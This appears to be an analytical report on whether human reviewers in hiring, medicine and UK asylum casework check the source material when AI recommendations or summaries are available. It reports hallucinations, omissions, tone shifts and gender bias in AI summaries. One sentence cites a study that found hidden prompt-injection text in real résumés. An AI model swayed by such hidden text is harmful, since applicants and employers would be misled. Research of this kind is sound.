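The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and says the basic tension would remain without it. In his experiment, however, recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

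### 181 recruiters and 44 applications each

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, all with at least a year's experience in human resources. He paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, judging only the candidates' ability in mathematics. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew how good each person was at mathematics.

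Each application initially showed little more than a name. Recruiters had to click a button to see the candidate's education or work history, and the platform recorded the clicks and the time. This is a more direct measure of reading than most studies offer, although it can't show whether a recruiter who opened a section took it in.

The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AIs, which recommended whether to interview the candidate but did not summarise the application. One AI was always right, one was right about 85% of the time and one about 75%. The instructions stated roughly how accurate each recruiter's AI was. The 85% AI was the best algorithm from an earlier experiment with about 400 software engineers.

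Recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. Dell'Acqua analysed only the remaining 32 applications and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 5,184 decisions. The figures below combine his estimates of each AI's effect with the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
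|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

### Did the better AI make recruiters worse?

Many people know this experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or no AI.

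Recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate made slightly more correct decisions than those without AI, and spent about a second and a half less on each application, but both differences could be due to chance. Recruiters with a 75% accurate AI took ten seconds longer than those without AI. So the weaker AI seems to have slowed recruiters down, and there is little sign that the better one made them careless.

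The comparison between the two imperfect AIs is closer to what Mollick describes, but the evidence is weak. Recruiters with the 75% AI were correct one percentage point more often than those with the other AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did better on the confidence-weighted scale (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). That scale gives the most points to a recruiter who is right and extremely confident, so one group can score higher than another without choosing better candidates.

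The number of clicks is the result most relevant to whether recruiters read the file. Recruiters clicked about eight times per application whichever AI they had, and the difference between the 75% and 85% groups was not significant (p = 0.29). They seem to have opened about as much of each application with the better AI as with the worse one or with none. The extra ten seconds may have gone into reading more closely or into hesitating over advice they did not trust.

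Two of the paper's other claims also look less convincing when checked against its tables. The weaker AI's estimated benefit was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the task and 3.1 in the second, although the abstract says recruiters learned to work with it and improved. Dell'Acqua also attributes the benefit to experienced recruiters, for whom it was 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the rest. The standard errors, 1.7 and 2.6 points, are too large to tell the two groups apart.

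### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins compared the recruiters' accuracy with that of the AI alone. Recruiters using the AI that was right 85% of the time were themselves right 74% of the time. Those using the 75% AI did about as well as it would have done alone. He concludes that organisations should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI made about 26 wrong decisions in every 100. About 18 came from overruling correct advice and about 7 from accepting wrong advice. The recruiters over-relied on the AI when they accepted around half of its errors, but they would have gained more by trusting it more often.

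The same calculation implies that recruiters using the 75% AI rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations, if they followed it 53% of the time and were still right 75% of the time. People who are right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to catch that many errors. The figures are adjusted averages and the AI's accuracy is approximate, but small corrections would not make the result plausible, so the 53% figure is not very reliable.

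Collins's advice to remove the recruiters works for a task with a known answer. The AI that was 85% accurate was built from the same kind of data as the test scores it had to predict. An asylum claim has no such score, and members of an admissions committee may disagree about what makes a good student. Nobody can confirm that an AI is right 85% of the time in those cases, which is one reason to want a person to read the file.

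Collins also doubts that the ten-point difference in accuracy between the two AIs caused the results. The instructions said that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to these words and ignored the percentages. The practice round would have done little to show them the difference, since in eight applications the better AI makes about 1.2 mistakes on average and the worse one 2. Collins expects that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would not replicate, but is more hopeful that the differences in time and effort would.

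### Professionals who could see everything

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

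The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the hiring version they had added up numbers for five minutes, and in the lending version they had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of them decided without AI. The others also saw AI grades for each characteristic and an overall grade. Some saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

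The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent the biased AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Beforehand, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that having an AI did not change how strongly such preferences affected participants' choices.

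This experiment provides evidence about automation bias, but it did not measure reading. There was almost nothing to read, and the six facts were on the screen next to the grades, so a professional who followed the biased AI had not skipped a file.

However, following the biased AI did not necessarily make participants' decisions less accurate. By the researchers' own measure, the biased hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%. They tested both models on the data used to build them, with cross-validation but no separate test set, so accuracy on new data may be lower. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

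In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested biased AI recommendations in a laboratory version of résumé screening and found that they influenced people's choices. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect subconscious bias. The test could be useful in training, although it may have alerted participants to what the researchers were looking for. The participants were not human resources professionals, so the experiment adds little to what Gaudeul and colleagues found with people who do this work. The reported effects are on participants' choices, not on how they read the résumés.

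### Does a written explanation draw more deference?

A fluent AI summary might be more persuasive than a verdict alone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. They drew 48 applications at random from the 531 entries to its 2024 challenge on health equity. The screeners were 72 experts connected with the programme and 156 people without that background, mostly business students.

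Screeners passed or failed each application on five criteria. Three were fairly factual, such as whether the product had at least reached the prototype stage. The other two called for judgement about whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order. The conditions were no AI advice, a verdict from the language model GPT-4 on each criterion, and the same verdict with a written rationale.

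Without AI advice, screeners passed 68% of applications. They passed 62% with the bare verdict and 57% with the rationale. The effect depended on what the AI had recommended:

| AI recommendation | Passed without AI advice | Passed with bare verdict | Passed with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

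The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row (p = 0.006). On factual criteria, screeners followed the bare verdict about as often as the explained one. This makes sense, because a screener can look up whether a prototype exists but not whether an application is "good enough", and so may welcome someone else's reasons on the second question. A summary that calls a personal statement "unfocused" may influence a reviewer in a similar way. But Lane and colleagues compared prose with a pass or fail verdict, so the experiment does not show how prose compares with a numerical score.

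In a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that screeners given AI advice, with or without rationales, did better than those given none. Screeners followed the advice more when it included a rationale, but their decisions were no better than with a bare verdict. The rationales may also have led them to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

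Some of the extra rejections also resulted from a threshold the researchers chose. They set the AI to pass an application only if its confidence reached 75% on every criterion, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and a more lenient one would have produced fewer negative verdicts for people to follow.

Experts were about as susceptible as the others to negative advice, so knowing the field was apparently not enough to guard against it. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux argues that people can learn to question and verify AI output. He may be right, but the experiment did not test a way of teaching this.

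Lane and colleagues also recorded clicks for three of their four groups of screeners. When the AI gave a reason for failing an application on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI. They may have found evidence against its decision as they looked further, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support. The count also covered the whole interface, so a click might have opened the scoring criteria rather than the application. Time spent doesn't show whether reading differed between conditions, because a countdown of two and a half minutes kept it much the same in all of them.

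Every screener in this experiment, including those without AI advice, could open an AI summary of the application in a separate tab. The comparison therefore shows how a rationale affected people who already had access to a summary. Withholding the tab from a random half of the screeners would have tested the effect of the summary itself.

### When the AI adds information

The best results for AI assistance come from two field experiments on micro1, an online recruitment platform. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report for the recruiter. The report rates each skill on a four-point scale, gives an overall score out of 100 and links to the video and transcript.

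In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score, or to one who also saw the AI report. A hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which kind of recruiter had chosen them. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 34 points.

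The second experiment made the AI interview part of a real application process for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. Shortlisted applicants from the AI process were 20.0 percentage points more likely to pass the final interview, with a standard error of 11.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the result is compatible with no effect. Only about a quarter of those invited completed the AI interview, and they may have wanted the job more than the rest, so any difference may not be due to the interview alone.

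The first experiment is good evidence that the reports helped, although the estimates are imprecise. Recruiters who had the reports chose applicants with weaker résumé scores and stronger results in the AI interview. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with the AI in 96.1% of cases about whether an applicant had shown any proficiency in a skill.

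Aka and colleagues mention that recruiters typically did not use the link to the interview video and transcript. They give no figures, but if this is right, recruiters made better choices without consulting either. That is a fair objection to the idea that skipping the source always harms selection. Few employers could have people listen to 1,108 interviews of at least half an hour each, and a short report may be far better than no interview.

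However, the recruiters without a report had no interview to read, so the AI report gave the others new information. A summary of an application condenses what the reviewer already has. At best, it saves time or draws attention to something the reviewer would have missed. A test of summarising would give both groups the transcript and only one group the report. The recruiters with the report might then do worse if they relied on its ratings while the others noticed something in the applicants' answers.

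The gains would probably be smaller for other jobs too. In the platform's historical data, information from the AI interview improved predictions of who would pass the final interview much more for junior applicants than for others. Aka and colleagues therefore treat their results as the upper end of what AI interviews can deliver. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. The study measured whether applicants passed an interview and has no data on how well they later did the job.

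### Feeling in control

Recruiters tend to say that they make the decisions themselves. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another said that the company did not use AI for any real decisions.

The same people said AI wrote job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised résumés and interviews. One said she did not need to double-check the applicants her AI tool had filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% that an AI agent had approved to the next stage. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the software followed her instructions.

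Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions. Under this arrangement, even recruiters who read the whole file would not have full control, because they might judge it by criteria that an AI had written.

The interviews come closest to everyday use of AI summaries, but they are the weakest kind of evidence about how common any habit is. The researchers contacted 560 people to find most of their participants, sought out those who already used AI, and had no logs to check the participants' accounts against. Still, recruiters have little reason to exaggerate how rarely people check the source.

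One participant used an AI note-taker in all his interviews and put its summaries in the file for the hiring manager. He said the full transcripts were available, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them." He had heard the candidates himself, but the hiring manager had only the summary unless they asked him what it had left out.

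## What does a summary get wrong or leave out, and do readers notice?

A reviewer can catch a false statement in an AI summary by checking one passage of the file. A misleading tone is harder to spot because the reviewer has to compare the summary with the whole text. An omission is harder still because nothing in the summary shows what is missing. Clinicians often miss errors in AI output, and they seem especially likely to miss omissions. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, social care and online shopping, and none of the studies that tested whether people notice these problems involved selecting applicants.

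### Three faults in one summary

Suppose that Dana, an invented applicant, wants a job managing a food bank. Her statement reads:

> I have run the warehouse at a food bank since 2021, with 4 paid staff. In 2023 I brought in a new stock system. The first months were difficult, and we twice ran out of baby formula, but by the end of the year we had cut waste by a third.

Her manager writes:

> Dana can be blunt, and a volunteer complained about it in 2022. She took the criticism well, and I would hire her again without hesitation. She has also taught herself Polish so that she can talk to more of the families who come here.

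The reviewer receives this summary:

> Dana has run a food bank warehouse since 2021, managing 14 paid staff. She introduced a stock system that led to repeated shortages of baby formula, although waste later fell by a third. Her manager would hire her again but describes her as blunt and reports a complaint from a volunteer.

The summary gives the number of staff as 14, which is wrong. A reviewer who looks it up will find the mistake in seconds, but 14 is plausible, so reviewers have no obvious reason to look.

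The summary's tone is also misleading, although its sentences about the stock system and the reference are roughly accurate. Dana describes early trouble followed by success, and her manager describes an old complaint followed by strong praise. The summary plays down the success and ends on the complaint. A reviewer who checked it sentence by sentence would find support for each of these statements and might conclude that the summary was fair.

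Finally, the summary omits that Dana speaks Polish, which could be the best reason to hire her if many of the new food bank's clients are Polish. The reviewer wouldn't know to look for this and could find it only by reading the reference. The summary also omits that Dana took the criticism well, which both leaves out a fact and makes the tone worse.

### Errors in medical summaries

Real summaries have similar problems. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists mistakes that reviewers found in summaries written by a GPT model. One summary described a patient as a former smoker, when the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. Others reported negative examination results as positive. In 15 cases the model replaced a redaction in the notes with invented information, such as "headache".

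Shifts in emphasis are harder to count, but clinicians do report them. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, one medical officer said that when a conversation covered several problems, the tool sometimes "emphasised the more minor problems". The officer had been in the room and so could notice a shift that someone who knew the patient only from the note would have had no way of detecting.

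*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-drafted notes most often left out psychosocial context (such as stress or social history), normal findings and symptoms patients reported. The nearest equivalent in an application is probably the personal circumstances behind a poor grade or a gap in employment. A model may treat these as background, but they can change how a reviewer judges everything else.

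The UK Home Office has published error rates for its asylum summaries, but the most detailed counts come from medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. A hallucination was a statement with no basis in the original data, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and these occurred independently, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

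The result also depends heavily on who counts the errors and how. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, had language models review notes for errors. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing model moved the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a confirmed failure. Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in others. A supplier's claim that its summaries are "95% accurate" therefore means little unless the supplier also explains what it counted as an error.

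In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number of omissions was probably higher. One hallucination called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the notes said "moderate", and a wrong adjective like this can matter as much as a wrong number.

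### The San Diego study of tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tried to measure how often summaries change the tone of a text and whether this affects readers. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers counted a framing change when the two labels differed, which happened in 26.42% of cases.

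The researchers tested whether summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of a text. They divided each original into thirds, converted each third and the summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased towards early text if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. On average, 10.12% of summaries met this criterion. The measure ignores the last third, where a product reviewer may well put the verdict.

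The study's third figure, a hallucination rate of 60.33%, comes from asking models whether news stories from after their training were true, and has nothing to do with summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly describes these as questions about the product reviews. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives results for three small models, and the average share of real stories they judged to be false is exactly 60.33%. One of them, Phi-3-mini, rejected 91% of the real stories and 98% of the fake ones, so it was calling nearly everything false. These results don't measure how often a model will invent a qualification when summarising an application.

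The framing figure is more relevant but may be too high. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of reviews in a test. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if no summary had changed the tone. Three of the four models in the earlier version had framing-change rates of 14.5% to 16% on Amazon reviews. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a review that is hard to classify probably has a summary that is also hard to classify, but some of the measured changes may still be noise. In the paper's example, a customer likes some features of a tablet but is disappointed and returns it. The summary also says that the customer is returning the tablet and seems fair enough, but the classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

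Peer reviewers objected more broadly that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising. They also pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the writer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is not. The paper's editor remarked that if all parts were equally valid, there would be no point in summarising.

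### Why 84% chose the product

In the study's experiment, 70 people read either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, 52% is close to chance, and neither figure shows how many people would have bought anything.

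The researchers chose extreme examples, in which the model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In the earlier version's results, only about 4% of Amazon summaries did this. Changes in the other direction were also common, most often from a positive review to a neutral summary. So the experiment is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change people's choices, but it doesn't show that AI summaries generally make products look better.

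The study also provides little evidence on whether readers notice a distortion, because participants who read a summary did not have the original to compare it with. They were consumers with little at stake, and each text described one person's opinion of a household product. A recruiter has several documents, a list of criteria and colleagues who may disagree. Alessa told Live Science that student profiles in school admissions are a high-stakes example where changes in framing could matter. I agree that they could, but we can't use the 32-point effect to estimate how much.

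The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3, were small or old by 2026 standards, but newer models were not reliably better at preserving framing. Two that the researchers added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the framing of interviews in 45.9% and 41.9% of cases, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four. Asking for a fair summary didn't help much either. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and preserve the tone, framing changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on Amazon reviews.

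### Lost caveats and gendered summaries

A summary can also make a claim sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with their scientific source texts. The ten models they tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5. Most produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

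This matters most directly for grant review. If an applicant writes that a treatment "reduced symptoms in 12 patients at one clinic" and the model shortens this to "reduces symptoms", the applicant appears to be claiming much more than the evidence supports. Some reviewers would be impressed and others would think the applicant careless, though the wording was the model's. The same could happen to a reference letter that limits its praise to one course or project.

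Other distortions only show up when someone compares many summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and created male and female versions of each. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, summarised both versions, as did two 2019 models, T5 and BART, which served as benchmarks. Since only the gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

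Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, while Gemma showed the largest. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language, and it played down women's needs more often. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that this bias comes from how one model was trained and is not an unavoidable feature of the technology. That seems right, although Llama 3's result covers only gender in care records, and the model might still treat applicants differently by accent, class or nationality.

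A care worker would be unlikely to notice Gemma's bias. Each person has only one record, and a summary that mentions a woman's anxiety before her fracture looks like an ordinary choice of emphasis. Even a worker who compared the summary with the full record might accept it. An organisation could find the bias by repeating Rickman's test on its own files.

An organisation would have to test its current model, because the studies by Rickman and by Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from 2025 or earlier. Their percentages may be too high or too low for the models of 2026.

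Applicants can also distort a summary on purpose. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text meant to influence the model in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés.

### What clinicians miss

Researchers plant mistakes to see who catches them, and managers can test their own staff with planted mistakes too, known as seeded errors.

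*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists had all the evidence in front of them, along with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

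| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong. They had the image on screen, unlike a reviewer who never opens the file. But the suggested ratings were recommendations, and an error in a summary could have a smaller effect than a wrong recommendation.

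The closest evidence on omissions in text comes from an experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI-written clinical notes. Physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. Other studies that found higher detection rates in people used easier tasks.

The physicians probably caught as many omissions as they did because medical notes follow a pattern. A doctor who reads about chest pain expects to read about the heart, and may notice if the note doesn't mention it. Applications are less predictable. Nobody would think it odd that Dana's summary doesn't mention Polish, so reviewers without the file might catch even fewer omissions than the physicians.

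Adding an AI checker may not solve this. The best automated judges in the study caught 24.6% to 36.9% of planted omissions, about the same as the physicians. They also wrongly flagged 2.7% to 6.2% of complete notes. These rates would change on real notes, because a real note can contain several errors.

Human checking is still useful. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and a person can often spot a wrong word because the sentence stops making sense. The review warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify, since the checker has to notice what is absent. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, longer than some admissions offices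 spend on a whole application.

### Do rarer errors do less harm?

A more accurate model gives reviewers less reason to check its summaries, as the reading-cost inequality implies, and its remaining errors may be harder to recognise. A poor model might list a degree from a university that doesn't exist in Dana's summary, while a better one would make her reference sound slightly colder than it is. The radiologists began to accept wrong suggestions after only ten correct ones, and a reviewer with a good model could see hundreds of accurate summaries in a row.

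However, errors that are harder to notice do not cause more harm in total if they are also much rarer. Suppose that 100 in 1,000 summaries omit something decisive and reviewers miss 70 of these omissions, roughly the physicians' rate. If a better model reduces the omissions to 20, reviewers can miss at most 20. When reviewers already miss 70% of omissions, any model that makes over 30% fewer of them will leave fewer uncaught, even if reviewers stop checking altogether.

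A better model helps less with faults that reviewers are good at catching, such as altered facts. As in the earlier example about the effort of reading, it can leave as many errors uncaught as a worse model if reviewers stop looking. The same applies to omissions when reviewers read the file, because they would probably catch far more than physicians who had only the note. Better models are therefore most clearly an improvement where reviewers already relied on the summary alone, and they carry more risk where reviewers still read the file.

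People also make mistakes when they write summaries, and a fair comparison has to include them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. They rated the AI's summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, sometimes because the clinician's summary lacked detail, and in one case because the clinician's summary left out something significant. Replacing a colleague's hurried notes with an AI summary might therefore lose little accuracy, provided someone still reads the file, as the colleague had to do to write the notes.

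## What happened when the UK Home Office summarised asylum interviews with AI?

In a 2024 pilot, Home Office caseworkers got through asylum interview transcripts about a third faster when they had an AI summary. The department published no measure of whether they still read the whole transcript. It has since given the tool to all its asylum caseworkers, and its specialists have failed a larger share of the summaries than they did in the pilot.

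The caseworkers were reviewers deciding real claims, so the Home Office example is more relevant than the studies of shoppers or physicians. However, nearly everything known about how they read comes from their own accounts.

### Two tools for one decision

To decide an asylum claim, a caseworker has to establish what the claimant says happened and how that fits with conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office has an AI tool for each part. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS), which uses a language model to turn an interview transcript into a short summary. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the department wanted caseworkers to learn or recall a case more quickly.

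The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on particular countries. It does not summarise the claimant's evidence. Caseworkers must open the full country document before relying on it. In the pilot, they reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries.

The ACS summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a statement such as "the claimant was detained twice" had to search the transcript for the passage. Johari (2026) objects on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog that the tool reconstructs the claimant's account without showing where the new version differs from the original.

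### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In the first eight-week phase, in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the summaries and 15 did not. In the second phase, in September and October, 45 had them and 15 did not. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

On average, people with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster. The Home Office does not say it assigned people or cases at random, and it warns that all its methods relied on self-reporting. Some of the difference could come from the people, the cases or how people kept their logs.

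APS saved more time. In a separate pilot in two other units, caseworkers with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research than a comparison group.

The survey of ACS users was small. After the first phase 26 people replied, and after the second only six did, so the Home Office left the second set out. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | Share | People out of 26 |
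|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would go on using the tool | 65% | 17 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the summary | 23% | 6 |

Critics of the tool often cite the last figure, which represents six caseworkers. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* also reported that fewer than half said the tool gave them the "correct information", but the 42% figure was about the amount of information, not its accuracy.

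Assessors checked decision quality by reviewing a dip sample, a small set of cases drawn after the work is done. A similar proportion of decisions met the standard in both groups, and the assessors linked none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that ACS "did not impact on decision quality".

That conclusion is too strong, because the department has not said how many decisions the assessors reviewed. If they reviewed 50 from each group, for example, a fall in the share of good decisions from 50% to 35% would miss statistical significance about two times in three.

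The evidence on overreliance is weaker still. The Home Office interviewed 11 users after the second phase, and none felt that the summary had influenced or could influence their decisions. But users also said it reminded them of the case and showed them the basis of the claim, which is a kind of influence. The American recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed felt equally in control, even though AI wrote their scoring criteria.

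### Summaries that no caseworker saw

A technical specialist checked each summary before it reached a caseworker. The specialists removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way.

The specialists' screening protected the claimants, but it meant caseworkers saw only approved summaries. The pilot therefore could not test whether caseworkers would notice a false statement or a missing fact, or how often a bad summary would lead to a bad decision. None of the poor decisions in the dip sample had to do with the tool, which is unsurprising because the specialists had removed the summaries most likely to cause one.

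The pilot was also too short to show much about habits. Caseworkers logged 334 cases, or about three per caseworker in each phase. Even if everyone in the second phase had also taken part in the first, the average would be under six cases, fewer than the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment. Caseworkers may have handled more cases than they logged, but automation complacency could take longer than this to develop.

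Removing the bad summaries may also have exaggerated the time saved. A model is more likely to fail on a long or confused interview, which also takes longer to read. Suppose the comparison group averaged 72 minutes per case, but the 9% of cases with transcripts too difficult for the tool took 120 minutes each. The other cases would then have averaged about 67 minutes. If the caseworkers with summaries had only those easier cases and averaged 49 minutes, the tool saved them about 18 minutes per case rather than 23.

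### Where did the 23 minutes go?

Ministers have promoted the tool by citing the time it saves, while assuring Parliament that caseworkers read everything. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer of 28 April by the minister Alex Norris, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding. A month earlier, when an MP asked about the merits of using AI, Norris cited the 23-minute saving.

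Both statements can be true, but they don't explain how people read the same transcript in a third less time. If 23 minutes is 32% of the original time, the average fell from about 72 minutes to about 49. For a 50-page transcript, the time per page would fall from nearly a minute and a half to about a minute. A fast reader might manage this, and many transcripts are presumably shorter.

The 72 minutes probably also included work beyond reading the file once. A caseworker has to work out the order of events, take notes and find passages again when writing the decision. If the summary provides the outline, the caseworker can read every page once and spend less time going back. This would be a real gain, and it is close to the Home Office's own explanation.

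Caseworkers might instead skim every page, reading closely only where the summary mentions something important, or they might leave part of the transcript unopened. If they skipped 32% of transcripts entirely and spent the usual 72 minutes on each of the others, the average would also be 49 minutes.

Records of which pages caseworkers opened, and for how long, would help to separate these explanations:

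| Explanation | Pages opened | Time pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker orientation | All | Steady reading, with fewer returns to earlier pages |
| Skimming | All | Very little time on some pages, especially those on matters missing from the summary |
| Skipping | Some or none | A group of cases with little or no time on the transcript |

Logs alone might not distinguish fast reading from skimming, so the Home Office could also ask caseworkers about details in the transcript but not in the summary. A caseworker who had read the transcript properly should know some of them.

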